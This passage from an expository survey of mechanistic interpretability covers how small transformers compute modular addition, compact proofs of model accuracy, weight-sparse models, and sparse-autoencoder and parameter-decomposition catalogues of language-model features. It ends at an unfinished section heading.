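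Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They compare it to the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and hope for a similar proof that some minds can understand all minds of a certain class, which they leave unspecified. The comparison is only suggestive at present, because carrying out a calculation may not amount to understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a network's calculation, but the owner of the cipher can also carry out every step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people would have good, concise explanations to help them, but whether such explanations exist is the question in dispute.

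A more promising argument starts from generalisation. A network that answers new questions correctly must have learned regularities in its training data, because it could not have stored the answers. Regularities allow shorter descriptions, so the network should contain structure that people could describe in fewer words than it would take to list its answers.

The argument doesn't show how short the description would be. A network trained on English text may have learned a few rules of grammar and a hundred thousand regularities about particular words. Each regularity could help the network with new sentences. A full list of them could be far shorter than a table of the network's answers and still be too long for anyone to hold in mind at once.

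Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do. A person who wants to guarantee that a network is safe needs more precision than one who wants to steer it roughly, and so may need a longer explanation. Explanatory optimism is compatible with long explanations, because people might understand each of a hundred thousand facts about a network, and look up whichever ones they needed, without ever finding a short rule that replaced them.

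## Small networks that follow a short rule

Researchers have found short rules inside several small networks, most of which do arithmetic. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In addition modulo 113, the count starts at 0 and returns to 0 after 112, so 80 + 50 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

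A lookup table for addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers and takes about 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A one-line rule gives the same answers by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. Anyone who trains a network on this task knows the rule beforehand, but not how the network arrives at the same answers.

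Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by a layer of 512 ordinary units. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

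### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network places the numbers around a circle. It gives each number *a* the angle *wa*, where *w* is 360° × *k* / 113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 14, each number is about 44.6 degrees further round than the one before it. Adding 113 to a number takes it round the circle exactly *k* times, so the angles start again at 113, just as the sums do.

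The calculation has four steps:

1. The network turns *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the angle for the sum:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. It compares the sum with each possible answer *c*:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

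4. It repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the score for *c*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. When *c* is the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency.

For the sum 80 + 50 at frequency 14, the angles are 328.1 degrees for 80 and 70.1 degrees for 50. They add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17. But 9 and 25 are only 3.2 degrees away from 17 at this frequency, and each gets a cosine of 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose one of them.

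The network avoids this by using five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This table gives all five equal weight, although their strengths in the network differ somewhat:

| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
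| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The five waves all peak together only at 17. The wrong answers that come closest are 1 and 33, which both score 2.6.

The rule doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to add modulo 59, changing only the random seed between them. Most used three to five main frequencies, and these were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The frequencies therefore have to be measured for each network, just as the refractive indices in the sine law have to be measured for each material. They make a very short catalogue, since five numbers between 1 and 56 take at most 30 bits.

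### The evidence from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first found the five frequencies in the network's parameters. The connections from the 512 units to the 113 scores consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at these frequencies, and the rest accounts for less than 0.55 percent of their overall size. They also found that 433 of the units mostly follow a simple formula with a single frequency. When they replaced those units' activations with the values from the formula, the loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy did not change.

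They then removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. That improvement matters little, because the loss was already below a millionth. The most convincing result came from removing the ten patterns in the activations that carry the cosines and sines of the sum. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

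The network memorised its training examples before it learned the rule. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the pairs, and during the first 1,400 passes through these examples it memorised the answers, somewhat like a lookup table. Over the next 8,000 passes the waves grew stronger, though the network still did badly on pairs it had not seen. Then the memorised answers faded and its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. In these experiments it depended on a pressure towards small parameters, which favours the waves because they need smaller parameters than the memorised answers do.

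### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can compute the same sums in different ways. They called the method of adding angles the "clock" and described an alternative, the "pizza", which uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle.

A clock face shows how the pizza works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, where sums wrap around after 12. The numbers 6 and 10 do too, but their halfway point lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs that add up to 4 have their halfway points on the line through 2 and 8, and every other sum has its own line. A network can therefore find the sum by checking which line the halfway point is nearest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

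The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the sums are 4 and 10. The formula for the score has an extra factor that reflects this:

score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite.

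Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in transformers that add modulo 59. In a network with constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. The network got 33 percent of the sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three. A network with normal attention showed no such dependence and got every sum right with three circles.

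Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the learned attention a network could use. Networks with little attention tended towards the pizza algorithm and those with a lot towards the clock, though wider networks needed more attention to produce a clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that answered every test sum correctly, only 34 percent passed a strict test for whether they arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, which the researchers left for later study.

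All these networks give the same answer to each input, so a description of their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. The researchers found the differences only by looking at the scores or removing some of the circles.

### One template for several mechanisms

Later work has made the difference between the clock and the pizza look smaller. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the final scores of supposed pizza networks, while the pizza formula accounts for 86 percent. This is because most units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle at one frequency are in the same place at twice that frequency, so the weaker response helps with the pairs on which the pizza method fails.

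McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. They modelled it on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

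Each of these evenly spaced lists is a coset. No such lists exist for 113, because it is a prime number. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. At frequency 14, for example, 9, 17 and 25 are neighbours. A unit with this frequency can narrow the answer down to such a group. Units with other frequencies narrow it down to different groups, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

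They also prove how many frequencies are enough for a network that picks them at random and weights them equally. By their formula, four frequencies are enough in addition modulo 113 to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score beats every other score by a tenth of its own value, and twelve are enough modulo 1,130,000. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

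McCracken and colleagues replaced the units in networks of one to four layers with simple wave formulas, and accuracy usually stayed at 100 percent. For addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them. However, a one-layer network without a learned circle for its inputs uses every possible frequency, and the researchers do not know why adding a layer or a learned circle reduces this to a handful.

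The template covers more networks than the clock or the pizza because it leaves out how a network combines the waves. That omission is reasonable for someone who wants to know what networks that do addition have in common, but someone who wants to predict what happens when a circle is missing needs those details.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked at the units just after the attention layer. A clock should produce a circle there, but both networks produced the same filled disc, as a pizza does. Comparisons across hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

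Their mathematical argument applies only to modular addition and assumes that the input to each unit is one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, which fits the first layer well. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues cannot settle the dispute, because they mainly tested the frequencies and the form of the final scores, which both sides accept. The two sides still disagree about how the network gets from those frequencies to the final scores.

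The waves themselves appear repeatedly across studies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric combination in an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

### Multiplication and shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of shuffling a deck of cards form another group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the account of modular addition to groups in general. In the paper's account, a network represents each operation as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices to combine the operations. Adding angles is a special case of this, because a matrix can describe a rotation.

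Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained in the same way on permutations, or shuffles, and found cosets instead. Three cards, for example, can be shuffled in six ways, and the two shuffles that put the ace in the middle form a coset. If one shuffle puts the ace in the middle and the next moves the middle card to the top, the ace ends up on top. Units that respond to such cosets can therefore compute where each card goes.

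In this small example, a grid that marks which position each card moves to contains the same facts as the cosets, so a researcher could describe the calculation either way. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that finding cosets does not by itself explain why a network's answers are correct. The explanation also depends on several other conditions, and Stander and colleagues had not explicitly checked how far the networks met them.

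McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks for every group. Their evidence so far comes from modular addition and from the permutation networks that Stander and colleagues studied, and they have not tested the many groups in between.

Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to be an exception, because earlier researchers found waves of every frequency and no clear pattern in networks that had learned it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. For the prime 17, a suitable order comes from repeatedly multiplying by 3, as in the cipher described earlier. This gives 10 at the third step, 5 at the fifth and 16 at the eighth. Multiplying 10 by 5 then only requires adding their steps, 3 + 5 = 8, and looking up the eighth number. That number is 16, which is also the remainder when 50 is divided by 17.

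When researchers arrange the numbers by step, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding angles. Besides this short rule, the network still has to store a list of the step for each number. When researchers find no short rule in a network, the reason may be that they are describing it in terms that make the rule long.

### Proving that a network works

A proof tests an explanation more strictly than a good fit does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had one attention layer and no layer of ordinary units. On average they got 99.92 percent of all possible inputs right.

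The networks follow a rule of giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Even when the input is one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets about 53 percent of the attention.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long by their measure, which is the number of arithmetic operations needed to check a proof.

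A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last number has a special role. Suppose the input is 41, 12, 5 and 30. The proof covers simpler inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, such as 41, 12, 12, 30 and 41, 5, 5, 30. If the network gives the correct answer for all these simpler inputs, it must also give the correct answer for the original. This reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³.

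Proofs can be made even shorter by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately and adding the results. This saves time, but the result can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 10 points in case A and none in case B, while another contributes none in A and 10 in B. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. A better method first calculates each part's average contribution in each case, then assumes the worst only about the variation around those averages.

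| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Separate worst cases, with averages | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Separate worst cases, without averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Checking every input leaves about a billion numbers to measure, one for each possible answer to each input. Across the 102 methods tested, shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers to measure, but they also proved less.

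A short proof can establish more when the explanation behind it is more faithful to the network. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. This is nearly true of all the networks, but closer to the truth for some. Proofs of the same length guaranteed a higher accuracy for those networks.

These results support the idea that understanding a network shortens the argument about what it does. But Gross and colleagues had already found the rule by ordinary methods, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. They also could not find a much shorter proof that the copying works.

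### Small errors without structure

The biggest obstacle was the small numbers that the rule leaves out. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of parameters. Each table is very close to a simple pattern, and so is their product. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, they had no short argument that the errors would stay small after multiplication. They had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

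Suppose a score contains 100 small errors, each of at most 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. In the worst case, they all point the same way and add up to 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the errors are almost certainly harmless, but a proof has to rule out the worst case. It can do this by listing the errors, but then the proof is long.

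Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors do not build up. If so, a network could follow a short rule and still need a long proof that nothing interferes with the rule. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would be shorter but would not guarantee anything about the worst case.

### Units as strips under a curve

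Yip and colleagues, several of whom had worked on those proofs, applied the same standard to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described the waves that enter and leave the layer of ordinary units, but not how the units turn the incoming waves into the outgoing ones. Zhong and colleagues had checked the corresponding step in the pizza algorithm by running the network on every input.

In the pizza, the halfway point has half the angle of the sum, so the units have to double it. Yip and colleagues noticed that each unit has its own starting angle φ for the incoming wave and almost exactly twice that angle for the outgoing wave. The starting angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into narrow strips. With infinitely many units, and leaving out the factor for the distance from the centre,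 the sum would be

∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ goes once round the circle. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs, and for the correct answer it is ⅔, or 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units, one of them at the peak of the curve, give 0.785. Sixteen give 0.693.

The units are like the segments of the curve in Mach's image of the geometer. The formula explains what the 512 units do together. A catalogue could record the starting angle of each one, but the exact angles hardly matter as long as they are evenly spread.

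In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, this approximation had an actual error of between 3 and 5 percent. The short proof, which does not run the network on every input, could only give an upper bound of 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring strips partly cancelling each other, which they could not account for efficiently. The explanation fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency coming in and going out.

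### Language models with mostly zero weights

Language models are too large for anyone to check every input, and they do many things besides arithmetic. One way to apply some of this work to them is to train a language model that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most of the weights must be exactly zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so there are fewer paths to follow.

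They gave the models simple tasks and, for each task, removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing it more connections, so greater accuracy again required a longer explanation.

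A readable model is of limited use for understanding a different one, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges". These translate between the activations of the sparse model and those of an existing ordinary model. They could help researchers study the ordinary model through the sparse one, though researchers would still have to test their findings on the ordinary model.

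*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The tests covered a sparse model for computer code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and a small ordinary model from the Pythia family. In ordinary models, the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

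Explaining each weight separately is a different kind of success from finding the rule for modular addition. With that rule, waves of five frequencies are enough to work out all 12,769 sums, whereas knowing what one weight does in a language model may reveal little about the next. Sparse training has made the parts easier to describe, but so far the descriptions form a catalogue rather than a short rule. Extending the catalogue to ordinary models would first require a way to divide their parameters into parts that people can interpret.

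## Catalogues of features and parameter components in language models

Researchers tried to catalogue a language model's activations before anyone had a way to divide its parameters into readable parts. Single units make poor catalogue entries because one unit can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In a small model that Anthropic trained for research, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suspect that networks hold more features than they have units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Any one piece of text involves few features, so the combinations rarely interfere with each other.

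### Learning a dictionary of features

To find these combinations, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a sparse dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations for one input, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as *x*. Each *f* is the strength of that feature on this input, and *b* is a fixed starting point. The autoencoder calculates each strength from the activations as an ordinary unit would, so no strength is below zero. Training adjusts the directions, weights and biases to minimise

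loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the description with one feature. A strength of 4.95 gives an even lower loss, because the error adds only 0.0025 while the penalty falls to 0.495. The penalty therefore makes the reconstruction slightly wrong even when an exact one is available. Some later autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

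Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 units. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers automate the labelling, since there are too many features to label by hand. They give a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask it what the first group has in common. To check the label, they have a language model mark which further texts contain the same concept, and measure how well the marks agree with the feature's strength. The result depends on which texts they choose. A vague label may still separate the strongest examples from random texts, and a narrow label may miss examples where the feature is moderately strong.

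### What an entry contains

One of the best-documented entries is a feature for Arabic script. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which its strength was above 5. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single unit matched the feature. The unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

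The entry has gaps, since the feature stayed inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different feature responded. The team also chose Arabic script because a computer can recognise it. They could not have checked a feature for texts about fantasy games in the same way.

Such an entry records when a feature is active and which predictions it favours, but not how the network detects Arabic script or how the feature combines with others. Removing the feature doesn't show this either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the problem with an experiment on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain stops its song at once, but finches recover their song after permanently losing that region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depend on this one.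 When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts can also partly compensate, so the effect depends on the rest of the network as well as on the removed part.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that people can use a catalogue only if they can understand each feature separately, since a dictionary of 25,000 features contains 312 million pairs, far too many to study one by one. Sparse autoencoders meet this condition for the activations they reconstruct, because the reconstruction is a sum of the features' contributions. But the next layer's response to several features need not be the sum of its responses to each. In the three-unit network, neither *a* nor *b* alone raises h₂ above 0, but together they raise it to 1. Separate entries for *a* and *b* could both be correct and still omit the carry.

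Transcoders address part of this problem. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using a sparse dictionary in between. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and follow the connections from one feature to the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The substitute model that linked Dallas to Texas and Austin used these cross-layer features. Each diagram of how its features combine covers only one prompt.

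### What it costs to name the features

Suppose a dictionary has a million features and 50 of them are active on a given input. Naming one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a list of 50 takes about 1,000. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves a little over 210 bits and leaves about 780. Recording the strength of each active feature with 7 bits adds another 350. The description also requires the dictionary. If each feature's direction consists of 4,000 numbers of 8 bits, the dictionary takes up 4 gigabytes, but the same copy can be used for every input.

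Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper limit that ignores the saving from order:

bits per token = number of active features × (bits per strength + log₂ of the dictionary size)

They apply it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at a point where the model has 768 activations per token. They compare a published sparse autoencoder with the raw activations and with a dictionary that has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens.

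| Description | Numbers to give | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last figure is the sum of 1,999 bits for naming the entry and 7 for its strength. The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the two numbers instead of adding them. The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure.

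The autoencoder's dictionary takes about 154 million bits to store at 8 bits per number. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so its total savings match the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens, or roughly a third of a novel.

However, this comparison leaves out the errors. The autoencoder accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the activations, so a typical error is about a quarter as large as a typical activation and takes only two fewer bits to state with the same precision. Listing all 768 errors would take roughly 3,900 bits, bringing the full two-part description to about 5,300 bits, hardly fewer than the raw activations take. The catalogue of features is a much shorter description only if the network can work without the information it omits.

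The evidence suggests that large models need the part of their activations that a catalogue of features leaves out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 that replaced the activations of a single layer with reconstructions from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

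### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to divide one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. Nobody had thought to look for such a feature, so in this case splitting taught them something about the model.

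Dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts are less clearly useful to people. Bricken and colleagues think that the model really has these separate features, because the features affect its predictions differently. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard them as wasted entries. At the extreme, a dictionary could contain one entry for each training text, which would make the catalogue a lookup table.

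Description length offers a way to decide which splits are worthwhile. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or it can have separate entries for A alone, B alone, and both together. These are the costs of recording which entries are active, if each entry has its own code:

| Inputs with both A and B | Entries | Average number active | Bits per input |
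|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A; B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | A alone; B alone; both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | A; B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | A alone; B alone; both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

If A and B are unrelated, they occur together in 1 percent of inputs, and the third entry makes the description slightly longer. If they usually occur together, the third entry makes the description much shorter. Splitting lowers the average number of active features in both cases, so a method that optimizes only for sparsity always splits.

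Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and chose the dictionary size that gave the shortest description. This dictionary contained pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained features that looked like whole digits from the training images.

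The result is appealing, but handwritten digits are much simpler than language. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a similar measure for their language model and found that total information generally did not track how interpretable the features were. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active features had a lower total because their errors were smaller. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the error fixed, but they have not shown that their method picks the most readable dictionary for a language model.

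They also propose arranging features in trees. For example, a feature for birds can be active only if the feature for animals is. If 10 percent of texts mention animals and 2 percent mention birds, coding the two features separately takes 0.61 bits per text. Coding the bird feature only when the animal feature is active takes 0.54 bits. The tree saves bits by recording a relationship between two entries, which makes the catalogue slightly more like a rule.

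### Finding concepts and acting on them

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in practical tasks. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which the autoencoders did worse than simple methods. The first covered 113 tasks of recognising a known concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The autoencoder's features gave no advantage over applying a standard statistical method directly to the model's activations. The second evaluation used 500 concepts and also tested whether features could steer a model's answers towards a chosen subject. Asking the model to mention the subject and training it further both worked better.

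After these results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues conclude more narrowly that sparse autoencoders are poor tools for acting on concepts people already have in mind, but good for discovering concepts nobody has specified. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about basketball players than the activations it came from. But someone who doesn't know what to look for cannot start with a standard classifier, whereas the dictionary provides a list of candidates.

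Their argument rests mainly on two successes. One is a study led by Movva, who is also one of the paper's two lead authors. Researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts and searched its features for ones that predicted an outcome, such as how many readers a news headline attracted. The dictionary for speeches in the US Congress included a feature for criticism of Congress's inaction. This is a good use of a catalogue, but the findings are about headlines and speeches. A list of features can reveal patterns in texts without faithfully describing how a network processes them. The other success, the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced "Austin" back to "Dallas", bears more directly on how a network works.

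### Whether networks are made of features

A dictionary is designed to describe features as directions, however the network represents them. If a network represents a quantity along a curve, for instance, the dictionary still has to describe it with separate directions. Hu and colleagues report evidence that the features are not the only way to divide a network's activations. When researchers train several dictionaries independently, individual features can differ between them, but the wider regions of activations that the features cover stay much the same.

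Bricken and colleagues also found evidence that the features are not just products of the method. They trained a second model that differed only in its random seed and built a dictionary for it. Features in the first dictionary had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for single units. But both models learned from the same data, so the dictionaries may match because both reflect patterns in that data. The Arabic feature's effect on predictions is better evidence that a model uses the feature, but the team could show such effects in detail for only a few features.

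In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned what he called the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network's activations consist entirely of features with separate meanings, so a complete list of features and their connections would be a complete explanation. The weaker claim, that some directions have clear meanings, has much more support. Smith worries that a network may behave as if it knew something that no feature represents. In an example from Dennett, a programmer remarked that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark may predict the program's moves well even if a catalogue of the program's parts would have no entry for that advice, because the habit results from many parts working together.

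By 2026, the debate was still unresolved. Hu and colleagues still list sparse autoencoders among the standard tools, alongside methods for studying single units, circuits, or the shape that activations form across many units. They recommend treating the choice among these as a hypothesis to test. On this view, a feature may be part of an explanation, but researchers still have to find out whether the network uses it, what it does and how it works with other parts.

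### Dividing the parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, take a different approach. Transcoders replace parts of a network with wider ones of a different design, which may compute things that the original could not. Dividing the original parameters avoids this, because any combination of the resulting parts is a possible setting of the same network. The team's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for parameter components that meet four requirements:

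- The components add up to the network's parameters.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the components it doesn't need, wholly or partly, leaves its output nearly unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose two components add 3 and −3 to the same score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one changes it by 3, so the method has to count both as needed. Even 100 unneeded components have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test, so the method tries random ones. It is called adversarial because it also searches automatically for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

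The third requirement also rules out a disguised lookup table. Someone could invent one component for each training text, each of which produces the right output for its text on its own, and then add a last component to make the total equal the network's parameters. This decomposition would explain nothing, but it would meet the first two requirements because the network would need only one component per text. It would fail the third because leaving some of the other components switched on would spoil the output.

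To keep components simple, the method builds each one from two lists of numbers. One list determines which pattern in the incoming activations the component responds to, and the other which pattern it adds to the outgoing ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a component needs only 3,840 numbers, while the layer has about 2.4 million weights. The paper calls these components subcomponents because researchers can join several into a larger component, though the team rarely found this necessary.

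They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which the method used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. In a separate test, they varied the number of allowed components by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features kept growing with dictionary size, so parameter components seem to split much less.

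Components and transcoders otherwise performed more similarly. When the team trained each method in its usual way, components reproduced the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This general advantage disappeared when the team trained all the methods for the same objective, although transcoders did worse when tested on objectives they had not been trained for. The team also asked a language model to identify which of several texts did not activate a given part. It did about equally well for components and transcoder features once the team excluded components of very low importance.

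The decomposition also leaves errors. When the model ran on only the components it supposedly needed, it predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. When the team instead removed random amounts of the other components, it did about as well as it had after 27 percent. A short search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions moderately, but a search sixteen times as long ruined them.

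Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible search, because an adversary can combine many tiny disturbances that would almost never line up by chance. Small errors of this kind also hindered short proofs about networks that find the largest number. The team suggests requiring only enough robustness for the changes researchers are likely to make, but doesn't know how much that is.

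### Six components or 150

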